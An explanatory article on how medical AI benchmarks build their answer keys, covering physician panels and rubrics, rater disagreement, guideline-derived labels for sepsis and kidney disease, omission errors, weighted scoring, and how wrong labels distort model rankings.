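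Voting is quicker than discussion. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted on each proposed grading criterion, and two votes were enough to keep it. The experts also wrote comments, which the developers used to revise the retained criteria. Voting improves accuracy when the voters' mistakes are independent. In that case, if each of three clinicians is right 80% of the time, at least two are right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases.

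### Physician-written rubrics

A single correct answer works better for a diagnosis than for a conversation, so physicians can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading open-ended answers. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Suppose one criterion adds 7 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and another subtracts 5 for recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. An answer that does both earns 2 points.

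*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-generated search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were written by physicians, each for one conversation, and the rest came from a consensus set shared across conversations. About 30% of all the criteria described content that an answer should avoid.

HealthBench also includes a file of responses that physicians graded against the 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses this file to study where their disagreement comes from. The file holds 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Most cases (94%) had exactly two physician judgements. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

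The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. If every case is treated as a pair of judgements, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgement as 1 for met and 0 for not met, and fitted a statistical model of this form:

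judgement = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect measures how strict or lenient a physician generally is, and the criterion effect measures how hard a criterion generally is to meet. The model divides the total variance among the three parts.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
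| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in how strictly physicians grade therefore account for very little of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder includes real differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognised, as well as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. They interpret all of the remainder as noise, and so overstate how much noise there is.

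The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the variance in physicians' judgements. If two judgements of the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within a case is half of 0.225, or about 0.11, which is about 62% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves roughly 60% for physicians reacting differently to the same case. Differences between responses on which physicians agree account for about 22%. Even on this lower estimate, reactions to particular cases account for far more of the variance than the grader's general strictness.

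In a second analysis, Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would divide the physicians. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. No medical specialty stood out reliably, and the wording and length of the text helped little. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They disagreed on only 13.4% where the medical answer itself was uncertain, perhaps because some criteria cover whether the response acknowledges the uncertainty, and two physicians can agree on that even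 if they would treat the patient differently. Supplying the missing facts should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation.

Physicians also disagreed most about responses of middling quality, although this is partly arithmetic, since a case that both graders pass cannot count as a disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, separately supports this finding. Two groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, graded the same 82,500 decisions, and their agreement was substantial overall. Where agreement was low, the answers were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up.

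Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this. They cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

### Sepsis as a hard case

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and it has no definitive test. Under the definitions in use in 2015, a diagnosis of severe sepsis required an infection, a failing organ, and a judgement that the infection had caused the failure. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, sent five invented cases to about 575 physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, and 94 completed the survey. Each case described the whole hospital stay, so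 the physicians knew how the patient had fared. They classified each case as septic shock, severe sepsis, sepsis, general inflammation without infection, or none of these.

Kappa across the five cases was 0.29. One case was a deliberately obvious control, a patient with bacteria in the blood who died of multiple organ failure, and 96% of the physicians called it septic shock. Without that case, kappa fell to 0.11, close to chance. A panel's kappa therefore depends heavily on how many easy cases the set contains, and any high figure, including the 0.90 reported for the panel in the ChatGPT Health triage study, may partly reflect easy cases.

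The physicians divided most evenly over a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock. Of these physicians, 48.9% diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock, while 29.8% chose "none of these". A majority of three physicians picked at random from this group would vote that the patient had at least severe sepsis about 48% of the time. A second panel of three would contradict the first about half the time. Each panel would still produce a definite label, so the answer key would not show this disagreement.

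The disagreement did not come mainly from poor knowledge of the definition. Physicians who felt strongly confident in using it agreed no better, with a kappa of 0.28. Rhee and colleagues also read the 172 written explanations for answers other than severe sepsis or septic shock, and only one showed a misunderstanding of the definition. In 49% of the explanations, the physician accepted the infection but thought the organ problems were absent or too mild. In another 22%, the physician saw both an infection and a failing organ but did not think the infection had caused the organ failure. The physicians largely agreed on the rule (f in the formula y = f(x)) but disagreed about the facts (x), such as whether this patient had pneumonia, which a more precise rule would not settle.

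Public health researchers have tried to replace these judgements with recorded events. *Sepsis in silico* describes the Adult Sepsis Event, a 2017 definition that a program can apply to hospital records. Under this definition, a patient has a presumed infection if clinicians ordered a blood culture and gave qualifying antimicrobial drugs for four days. The definition also requires evidence of organ dysfunction, such as starting a drug to raise blood pressure.

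The rule still depends on clinical judgement, because the doctors on the ward decide whether to order the culture and continue the drugs. If they treat a patient for suspected pneumonia for four days but the patient actually has heart failure, the program still counts an infection.

Researchers usually test such rules against clinicians' chart reviews. *A surveillance method to identify patients with sepsis from electronic health records* did this for 490 patients at one Hong Kong hospital and found the record-based rule more accurate than methods using administrative data, such as hospital diagnosis codes. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reached the same conclusion in a study covering 2009 to 2018. These results support using the rule to count cases across a population. They are weaker evidence that its label is right for an individual patient, because the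 chart reviewers had to make the same kinds of judgement that divided Rhee's physicians.

### Objections to panels

The most obvious objection to clinician panels is their cost. Bassett and colleagues put the cost of their two-specialist panels at about $40 per case, compared with one or two cents for the cheapest models. Cost also limits the number of raters. With only two graders per case, as in most of the HealthBench file, a disagreement could mean that the case is contested or that one grader made a mistake. Organisers can save money by using extra clinicians only for disputed cases, but then nobody rechecks the cases where the first clinicians agreed on a wrong answer.

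Clinicians who trained in similar ways may well make similar mistakes. If each of three clinicians has a 40% chance of being right about a certain kind of case, a majority vote is right 35% of the time. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that image-recognition models consistently misclassified. Dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels was 0.61 on ordinary images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Their agreement with each other fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. The two measures are different versions of kappa, so they are only roughly comparable. But if the reference labels are right, these results suggest that the dermatologists often chose the same wrong answer, and that a vote would have made it the reference label. Recruiting clinicians from different hospitals and countries may reduce shared mistakes, but it is also likely to increase disagreement.

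Hindsight is another problem, because a panel that reads a complete record knows test results that the treating doctor did not yet have. Bassett's panels read the record of the whole stay and then had to list the diagnoses that were reasonable at admission. The models had the same record, so comparing them with the panels is fair, but the comparison with the ward doctors is less fair because they had to work as the information came in. The simplest remedy is to hide everything in the record that came after the decision.

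Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues object in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025) that HealthBench relies on expert opinion when stronger clinical evidence is available. They argue that its rubrics may turn regional habits and individual quirks into a standard. They are especially concerned about poorer countries, because local guidelines there can differ and the benchmark has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking each criterion to a dated version of a guideline, weighting the criterion by the GRADE rating of the evidence, and allowing exceptions where the context calls for them.

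This is a good argument for showing the evidence behind each criterion, but a weaker one for removing clinicians' opinions. Guidelines also contain a lot of opinion, as the obstetric bulletins showed. Kaul and Khurshid traced most of HealthBench Professional's clinical criteria to guidelines or similar documents, so the two approaches may overlap more than Mutisya and colleagues suggest. Someone still has to decide when an exception applies, which requires the kind of judgement a panel provides.

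The worry about individual physicians' quirks is harder to assess. Borgohain and Mariathas found that a physician's general strictness hardly affects the grading, but their data cover only the 34 shared criteria. An individual physician's habits are more likely to affect the criteria written for a single conversation.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

Another response is to stop forcing a panel's opinions into one answer. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, recommends labels that express how likely the disease is. If three radiologists read an ultrasound sign differently, the label could record the spread of their opinions.

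Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a way to score models against such labels. They used skin photographs covering 419 conditions. For each photograph, dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with ties allowed. Of the six dermatologists who assessed one growth, four listed haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

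The standard method gives a condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and adds up the weights across the dermatologists. If tied conditions share a rank, haemangioma gets 3.5 and melanoma gets 3.33, so the answer key lists only haemangioma. Stutz and colleagues compared two image classifiers that each suggested three conditions. Both models included haemangioma and so are correct against this single label, but only Model B also included melanoma.

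Stutz and colleagues instead treat the weights as uncertain estimates. A program draws many plausible sets of weights, 1,000 per image in their main experiments, and checks the classifier's list against the top condition in each draw:

adjusted accuracy = (1/M) × Σ [top condition in draw m is on the list]

M is the number of draws, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The evaluator averages the result over all the images. For this growth, Model B scored 100% and Model A scored 70%, because melanoma ranked first in many of the draws. With a different statistical model for producing the draws, the scores were 99% and 52%. Model A loses marks either way, but how many depends on the choice of statistical model, which the dermatologists' answers do not settle. The evaluator must also choose how far to trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues say the right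 level of trust is generally unclear, and they report results for a range of values.

The top condition was substantially uncertain for at least a quarter of the images. Scoring against a single label typically overestimated the classifiers' accuracy. When the classifiers had to match the top two or three conditions instead of just the first, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many images still had no clear risk category.

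*STABLEVAL* (2026) extends the idea to graders, estimating how strict each one is and how ambiguous each item is. For HealthBench, adjusting for strictness would probably change little, because the physicians are about equally strict. Estimating ambiguity would be more useful, because it could separate a model's clear failures from cases where two physicians disagreed and the model agreed with one of them. But two graders per case provide little information for this estimate, so evaluators would need more ratings. None of these methods corrects a mistake that the whole panel shares. If all six dermatologists had overlooked a condition, the label would give it little or no weight, and would look more certain the more closely they agreed.

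## Errors that guideline-derived labels miss, and sound decisions they mark wrong

A program that applies a guideline's rule correctly can still give a patient the wrong label if the recorded measurement is wrong or the patient has a second illness that the rule leaves out. A label can also be correct but cover only part of the care a patient needs, so a model can match it and still give dangerous advice. Clinician panels catch some of these errors, depending mostly on what the organisers show and ask them.

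### Measurements that are wrong, temporary or close to the threshold

Creatinine varies from test to test even when the kidneys have not changed, because laboratory methods are imprecise and diet, hydration and some drugs shift the level. Lin, Fernandez and colleagues (2015), in *False-Positive Rate of AKI Using Consensus Creatinine-Based Criteria*, estimated how often this variation alone would meet the KDIGO creatinine criteria for acute kidney injury. They used data from 2,267 real patients to simulate patients whose true creatinine stayed constant, then added laboratory error and a biological variation of 4.4% to each test. After four tests, 8.0% of the simulated patients had met the criteria. Four tests is realistic, because 75% of the real patients had that many within 48 hours at some point in their stay.

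Most of the false diagnoses were in people whose creatinine was already high. The false-diagnosis rate was 2.0% for a true creatinine below 1.5 mg/dL and 30.5% at 1.5 or above. This is because KDIGO's 0.3 mg/dL threshold is fixed, while biological variation grows with the creatinine level. A variation of 4.4% is about 0.04 mg/dL at a creatinine of 0.9 and about 0.13 at 3.0. Biological variation alone would produce a rise of 0.3 or more between any two tests about one time in 20 in a patient whose creatinine is stable at 3.0, and practically never in a patient stable at 0.9.

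Suppose a man with long-standing kidney disease has creatinine levels of 2.4, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.5 mg/dL in four tests over two days. His guideline-derived label is acute kidney injury because the level rose from 2.4 to 2.7. A model that uses the whole series and answers "stable chronic disease" is marked wrong, even though that answer is probably right.

*International Criteria for Acute Kidney Injury* defends the low threshold because patients with small rises die more often and develop more chronic kidney disease, even after adjustment for age and other illnesses. That is a good reason to watch these patients closely, but many of them could still be false positives even if the link holds across the whole population. CLN, a laboratory medicine magazine, reports different guidance from the professional body AACC, which uses a rise of 0.20 mg/dL for baselines below 1.00 and a 20% rise for higher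 baselines. Under that rule, the man at 2.4 would lose his label because he would need a rise of 0.48, and Patient B from the earlier KDIGO example, whose creatinine rose from 0.90 to 1.19, would gain one.

Sawhney, Marks and colleagues (2015), in *Maximising Acute Kidney Injury Alerts*, compared a rule of this kind with clinical judgement in 4,464 Scottish patients whose case notes a nephrologist had reviewed. The rule was the automated alert that hospitals in England use, which follows KDIGO. It flagged 90.5% of the patients whom the nephrologist had diagnosed with acute kidney injury and 14.0% of those with only chronic disease.

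The 14.0% rate would probably be lower on an ordinary ward, because every patient in the study had a creatinine of roughly 1.5 mg/dL or more, the range where Lin and colleagues found most of the false positives. The nephrologists also used an older definition, RIFLE, which has no criterion for small absolute rises, so some of the disagreement comes from differences between the two definitions rather than from the nephrologists' clinical judgment.

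The alert detected 86.4% of cases on surgical wards, compared with 95.5% in intensive care. Sawhney and colleagues suggest that surgical patients had fewer earlier tests to serve as a baseline. When they had the program check for a later fall in creatinine, overall detection rose to 96.4%. A benchmark built on old records could use these later results, which would not be available to a model answering on the day.

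Clinicians who see the whole series can correct some of these labels. In *Clinical adjudication in acute kidney injury studies* (Liu, Vijayan and colleagues, 2016), three nephrologists judged whether 408 intensive care patients had moderate or severe kidney injury. The panel disagreed with the KDIGO criteria on only 13 patients, diagnosing injury in six who did not meet them and rejecting the diagnosis in seven who did. The study's instructions encouraged this kind of judgement. Panellists could diagnose injury in a patient who died before meeting the criteria or whose creatinine was unreliable after large volumes of fluid, and could reject the diagnosis if urine output had dropped only briefly.

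The results of a urine test that predicts kidney injury agreed with the panel's decisions, although the panel had not seen them. The median reading was 2.78 in the six patients the panel added and 0.52 in the seven it removed. This is some of the best evidence that clinicians overrule a threshold for good reasons, but it comes from 13 patients, and the three nephrologists were unanimous on only five of them. The median of 0.52 is also above the test's lower cut-off of 0.3, so the panel may have cleared some patients who were at risk. Liu and colleagues also use the panel's decisions as evidence that the urine test works, so neither can fully confirm the other.

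Chronic kidney disease raises a further problem because the abnormality has to last. Doctors use creatinine to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood (the eGFR) and measure albumin, a protein, in the urine. The diagnosis requires an eGFR below 60 or raised albumin on two occasions at least 90 days apart. Hirst, Vazquez Montes and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of a single eGFR and eGFR-estimating equation on chronic kidney disease*, studied 485 people over 60 who had been tested on both occasions. On the first test alone, 64% met the criteria for the disease, compared with 39% when both tests were used. Of the 311 people with a positive first test, 121 lost the diagnosis. Changing the formula for eGFR removed it from about another one in 12.

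Most of these people had a second test because the first was abnormal, so 64% is far above the rate among older people in general. Other studies found smaller losses. In *CKD classification based on estimated GFR over three years*, 23.8% of people whose first eGFR was below 60 were above 60 at follow-up. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease in Patients with Diabetes in Extremadura (Spain)* reports a prevalence of 31.0% on a single test and 25.3% with confirmation, a drop of nearly a fifth. Albumin results are even less stable. *Strategies and cost-effectiveness evaluation of persistent albuminuria screening among high-risk population* reports that only about half of first positive tests in early disease are positive when repeated.

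A benchmark can easily leave out the three-month requirement. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) tested five language models on 284 adults in Bangladesh, 112 of whom were labelled as having early chronic kidney disease. The labels were based on eGFR, urinary albumin or both, and the models were given neither. Kabir and Munira write that the diagnosis followed standard clinical guidelines, but their description of the labels does not mention a second test. If there was no second test, at the rates above roughly 20 to 44 of the 112 would lose the label on retesting, and a model that had called those people healthy would have been right. A panel given the same single test could do no better, unless the organisers let it answer "undetermined" or showed it a later result.

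### Patients who are exceptions to the rule

Even with accurate measurements, a rule written for one disease can suit a patient badly. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, a study that the US magazine Managed Care reported in 2005, describes a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. If her doctor followed the guideline for each condition, she would take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, at five different times.

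A benchmark built from single recommendations would make each of these drugs the correct answer to a separate question, so a model that got every question right would have prescribed the whole regimen. A model would lose a mark for suggesting that the least useful drug be left out, although many doctors would do the same. Goodman and Boyd point out that trials of drugs for one condition exclude people who have other conditions, so combining the guidelines more carefully would not supply the missing evidence.

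Some exceptions are much simpler. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives the example of a patient with a heart attack, who should receive aspirin unless allergic to it. Suppose a hospital treats ten such patients, one of whom is allergic, and gives aspirin to seven of the other nine. If the allergic patient counts as a failure, the hospital scores 70%. If evaluators exclude that patient, it scores 78%, and if they give credit for withholding the drug, it scores 80%. Benchmark makers face the same choice. Excluding the allergic patient avoids a wrong label, but the benchmark then doesn't test whether a model would notice the allergy.

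Other exceptions depend on the order of events. Kaul and Khurshid describe a published case of a heart patient who improved when a doctor cut the number of drugs. Some of the patient's symptoms were side effects of an earlier drug. Doctors can mistake such side effects for a new disease and prescribe another drug to treat them, which is called a prescribing cascade. The remedy is to undo an earlier step, which guidelines rarely describe. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians that cites guidelines and similar documents, it missed the cascade and raised the dose of furosemide, a diuretic the patient needed less of. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical users also missed the cascade. An answer key built from the same guidelines would probably have missed it too. One case does not show how often guideline-led answers go wrong in this way.

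A study by Stephen Persell and colleagues provides better evidence on frequency. Physicians could record a medical reason for overriding computer alerts about 16 measures of care for chronic disease and prevention, and a panel of peers then judged the reasons. According to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010), physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months, 36 of them without any medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* reports that in 78 cases the physician had recorded that the patient did not have the diagnosis behind the alert. The program had started from a wrong fact in those cases, so the treatment decision was not in question.

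A panel can recognise an exception if the case file records the allergy, side effect or other illnesses that justify it, but will usually miss one that nobody wrote down. *From exception to insight*, a 2026 study of appeals against quality scores, mentions patients who decline a procedure or arrive too late for it. Written test cases often omit such details, which leaves both the panel and the model no reason to depart from the guideline.

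### Answers that match the label but omit a step or add a harmful one

Many answer keys list one correct action per case. If the key for a simple urinary infection lists the right antibiotic, a model that recommends it gets full marks, even if it also prescribes an opioid for the pain or doesn't say which symptoms mean the patient should return.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure these errors. It starts from 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists in ten specialties at Stanford Health Care. Physicians altered details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists also chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the right advice, producing another 1,000 versions.

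To build the answer key, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case. They received 17,278, and merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out could harm the patient. A score of 3 or less means recommending it could cause harm, and scores from 4 to 6 mean the balance is uncertain. Scores of 1 and 9 mean the harm could be severe.

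One patient is a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and told her which symptoms needed emergency care. The grader found no errors in this answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion. A one-line label such as "do not repeat the infusion" would distinguish these two answers, but an answer that advised stopping the drug without offering a referral or a warning about symptoms would also get full marks.

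Each of the main models and clinical AI tools made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of these errors. For comparison, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. Four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates.

The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omitted actions were counselling or follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The general-purpose models scored higher when prompts asked for complete advice. The harm rates are based on the assumption that a doctor would follow the answer as a complete plan. They measure potential harm in a chosen set of cases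 and do not estimate how many patients AI advice has injured.

Omissions can also cluster in certain topics. *IatroBench (2026)* scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, meaning advice that makes a risky activity safer, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts and Claude Opus averaged 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several other scenarios. An overall average would hide a gap like this, and so would an answer key that gives credit only for the main recommendation.

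A panel that settles on one diagnosis or treatment per case misses the same errors as a guideline label. Asking clinicians to write a full plan may not solve this, because they leave things out too. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for the same cases, some with AI help. Physicians with AI help did better than those without it, but they often left out good recommendations that the AI had made and still scored below many AI systems working alone. The main strength of the NOHARM method is that raters judge a prepared list, which is easier than remembering every step, but they may never have seen an action that none of the eight models proposed.

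### Scores that treat every miss alike

Accuracy gives a missed emergency and a needless blood test the same weight, which can be misleading, as Sawhney and colleagues' data show. They considered limiting kidney alerts to the more severe stages, 2 and 3, to give doctors fewer false alarms. The table leaves out patients with mild or uncertain diagnoses and treats the nephrologist's diagnosis as correct.

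| Alert rule | Acute kidney injuries missed (of 525) | False alerts in chronic disease (of 2,185) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50 | 305 | 87% |
| Stages 2 and 3 only | 220 | 45 | 90% |

The restricted rule has higher accuracy than the full rule, but it misses more than four times as many injuries. It also delays the alert for many of the patients it detects, so 67% of patients with acute kidney injury would get a late alert or none. Restricting the alerts removes 260 false alerts but adds 170 missed injuries, so the full rule is better for anyone who considers a missed injury more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alert. Most doctors would probably prefer the full rule, since late recognition is common among patients who die. Sawhney and colleagues cite a British inquiry into deaths with acute kidney injury, which found that staff had recognised the condition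 late in 43% of the patients who developed it in hospital.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by weighting errors. A mild harm counts 1, a moderate harm 8 and a severe harm 24. Precision is the weighted share of a model's recommendations that the experts rated appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model covered. The main score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

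Suppose a case has five appropriate actions, each weighted by the harm of omitting it. One has a weight of 24 (severe harm), one has a weight of 8 (moderate), and three have a weight of 1 each (mild), for a total of 35. Model A omits the three minor actions, and Model B omits only the one with a weight of 24. Neither recommends anything harmful, so both have a precision of 100%. Model B has the higher unweighted recall, at 80% against Model A's 40%. Weighting reverses the order, giving Model A a recall of 32/35 (91%) and Model B a recall of 11/35 (31%). Their weighted F1 scores are 0.96 and 0.48.

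Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest ones that kept the ranking of models stable. The weights therefore do not measure how much patients suffer, and the data cannot show whether a severe harm is 100 times as bad as a mild one. Still, any reasonable set of unequal weights is likely to be closer to clinical priorities than equal weights.

A panel alone does not fix this problem, because evaluators can score its labels by plain accuracy too. The panel also has to rate severity, and clinicians agree on severity less than the 95.5% agreement reported by Wu and colleagues suggests. That figure is for appropriate and inappropriate actions, and three ratings count as agreeing if they are within two points of each other, so 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. For scoring, an error counts as severe only if all three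 raters called it severe. This prevents a single rater from making an error count as severe, but it also means that one lenient rating can cut the weight of a dangerous omission from 24 to 8.

### Labels that rest on weak evidence

Most answer keys omit the strength of a recommendation, so a model loses as many marks for weighing poor evidence differently from the guideline panel as for ignoring several large trials.

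A source can also omit a treatment that works. Kaul and Khurshid demonstrate this with a question about how useful ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, would be for a 28-year-old woman who had nine hospital admissions for pancreatitis in a year. She had a variant of uncertain significance in CFTR, a gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, and according to the published case report, the pancreatitis resolved.

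Kaul and Khurshid ran the question through the automated checks behind RxQA, a set of medication questions based on official US drug labels. A language model compared the possible answers with ivacaftor's drug label and accepted "ineffective" as correct. But a drug label describes approved uses, and doctors often prescribe outside them. In some fields, such prescribing accounts for 30% to 80% of all drug use. When the researchers attached the case report, the model changed its answer to "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, so the report did not make it answer "effective" regardless of the patient.

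One recovery is weak evidence that ivacaftor works, but it is enough to show that "ineffective" was too strong an answer, since the drug label did not support that either. Pharmacists also check RxQA's questions and might have caught this one.

Research on doctors and their families suggests that people with medical knowledge treat weak recommendations differently from strong ones. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records to study adherence to 63 medication guidelines. Patients without a doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. The rate was 3.8 percentage points lower among otherwise similar patients who were doctors or their close relatives. The gap was larger for recommendations with a weaker clinical motivation, as one would expect if informed people were using some judgement about which advice to follow.

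A panel can express this kind of doubt if the organisers allow it. Wu and colleagues' raters could score an action as uncertain, which gave it a weight of only one third. But clinicians who learned a weak recommendation in training may rate it highly out of habit, so the panel also needs to see how strong the evidence is. Collections such as CPGBench already record the strength of each recommendation, so evaluators using guideline labels could easily report scores for strong and weak recommendations separately.

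### Telling a justified deviation from a mistake

Defenders of guideline labels would be partly right to reply that many departures from guidelines are plain mistakes, and that an answer key that excused them would reward careless answers. The late diagnoses in the British inquiry were not subtle exceptions, and even in Persell's study, where physicians had to give a reason for each exception, the panel found 19 inappropriate. It rejected 10.8% of the exceptions for diabetes but only 0.6% of those for preventive care.

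The finding that 93.6% of exceptions were appropriate also applies only to departures that a physician had thought about and recorded, which excludes cases where a doctor forgot to prescribe a drug. The study took place at a single centre without financial incentives, and Global Family Doctor cautions that such incentives could change the result. The figure therefore can't be applied to all departures from guidelines by doctors, and still less to those by language models.

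The Swedish data are evidence against ignorance of the guideline as the main reason patients miss out on recommended drugs. If it were the main reason, doctors' families should follow the guideline more often than other people, but they follow it slightly less often. The study measured adherence, not health, so it doesn't show whether their departures from the guideline were wise. Doctors may treat their relatives on a hunch or give in to them too easily.

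Several kinds of evidence can separate errors from sound decisions. One is a specific reason that someone else can check against the record, such as an aspirin allergy, rather than an appeal to "clinical judgement". Another is a measurement that played no part in the decision, such as the urine test in Liu's study or a repeat kidney test after three months. A third is how clinicians respond when questioned. After feedback on the 19 inappropriate exceptions, physicians changed the patient's care in eight cases, which suggests that those eight had been mistakes. The other 11 are harder to interpret, because a physician may keep to a decision out of stubbornness or because the reviewers missed something.

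Evaluators can apply the first of these tests to language models by asking for a reason along with the answer. In the earlier example of the woman with iron deficiency, a model might answer that her diabetes status is undetermined because anaemia can raise HbA1c. A reviewer can confirm both the anaemia and the medical claim. A model that gives the same answer because the readings are "borderline" does not account for the effect of anaemia. Models can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, so the reviewer has to check the reason against the case file, not just judge how sensible it sounds.

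Persell's reviewers needed less than five minutes per exception, but they reviewed 65 exceptions for every change in a patient's care, which is up to about five hours of work. Review should be more worthwhile for a benchmark, because each reviewed departure also corrects or confirms a label used to evaluate every later model.

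## How a faulty answer key or grader changes the score, and how to audit it

Wrong labels lower some models' scores and raise others'. The effect depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the key. If a language model grades the answers, its grading errors change the score in much the same way.

### The effect of wrong labels

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs emergency care today. Suppose a model gives the clinically sound answer with probability A, the key is wrong in a share e of cases, and the two sets of errors are independent. The model matches the key when both are right, which has probability A(1 − e). It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Therefore:

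measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

If the model is right 95% of the time and the answer key is wrong in 10% of cases, measured accuracy is 85.5% (both right) + 0.5% (both wrong) = 86%. A perfect model would score 90%.

Suppose another model follows the answer key's faulty rule in every case. It scores 100% but is correct only 90% of the time. Its score is 14 points higher than that of a model that is 5 points more accurate.

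Independent errors alone would not reverse the ranking. They shrink the gap between two models by a factor of 1 − 2e, so models that are right 95% and 85% of the time would score 86% and 78%. The order changes only when a model shares the key's errors. A more general formula drops the assumption of independence:

measured accuracy = A − e + 2s

Here s is the share of cases in which the model and the key are both wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time would beat the 86% score if s were above 3%. In a test of 1,000 cases with 100 wrong labels, the model would have to repeat more than 30 of the key's errors, compared with about 10 expected by chance. This could easily happen if the model learned the same guideline that the benchmark's developers turned into code, or if a similar model helped write the labels.

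When a question has many possible answers, a model's wrong answer seldom matches a wrong answer in the key by chance. If the model's errors are independent of the key's, its measured accuracy is therefore close to A(1 − e), where A is its true accuracy and e is the fraction of the key's answers that are wrong.

### What an audit of disagreements misses

The table shows the expected results for 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The careful model is right in 950 of them, and the rule-copying model in 900.

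| | Careful model | Rule-copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Key right, model right | 855 | 900 |
| Key right, model wrong | 45 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model right | 95 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model wrong | 5 | 100 |

To save time, evaluators may ask clinicians to review only the cases in which the model and the key disagree. The careful model has 140 such cases. If the clinicians are always right, they correct 95 labels and the model's score rises from 86% to 95.5%, close to its true accuracy of 95%. The rule-copying model never disagrees with the key, so the clinicians review none of its answers. They miss all 100 of its errors, and its score stays at 100%.

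Statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises against using it to estimate accuracy. Reviewing the disagreements can show whether the test or the comparison method is right more often, but not by how much. To get an unbiased estimate, investigators must also check at least some of the agreements against a reference standard.

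Evaluators who test several models can reduce the problem by correcting one shared key. If they apply the careful model's 95 corrections and rescore both models, the rule-copying model falls to 90.5% and the ranking is right. This works only because the test included the careful model, since nobody would have found a disagreement to review if every model had copied the rule.

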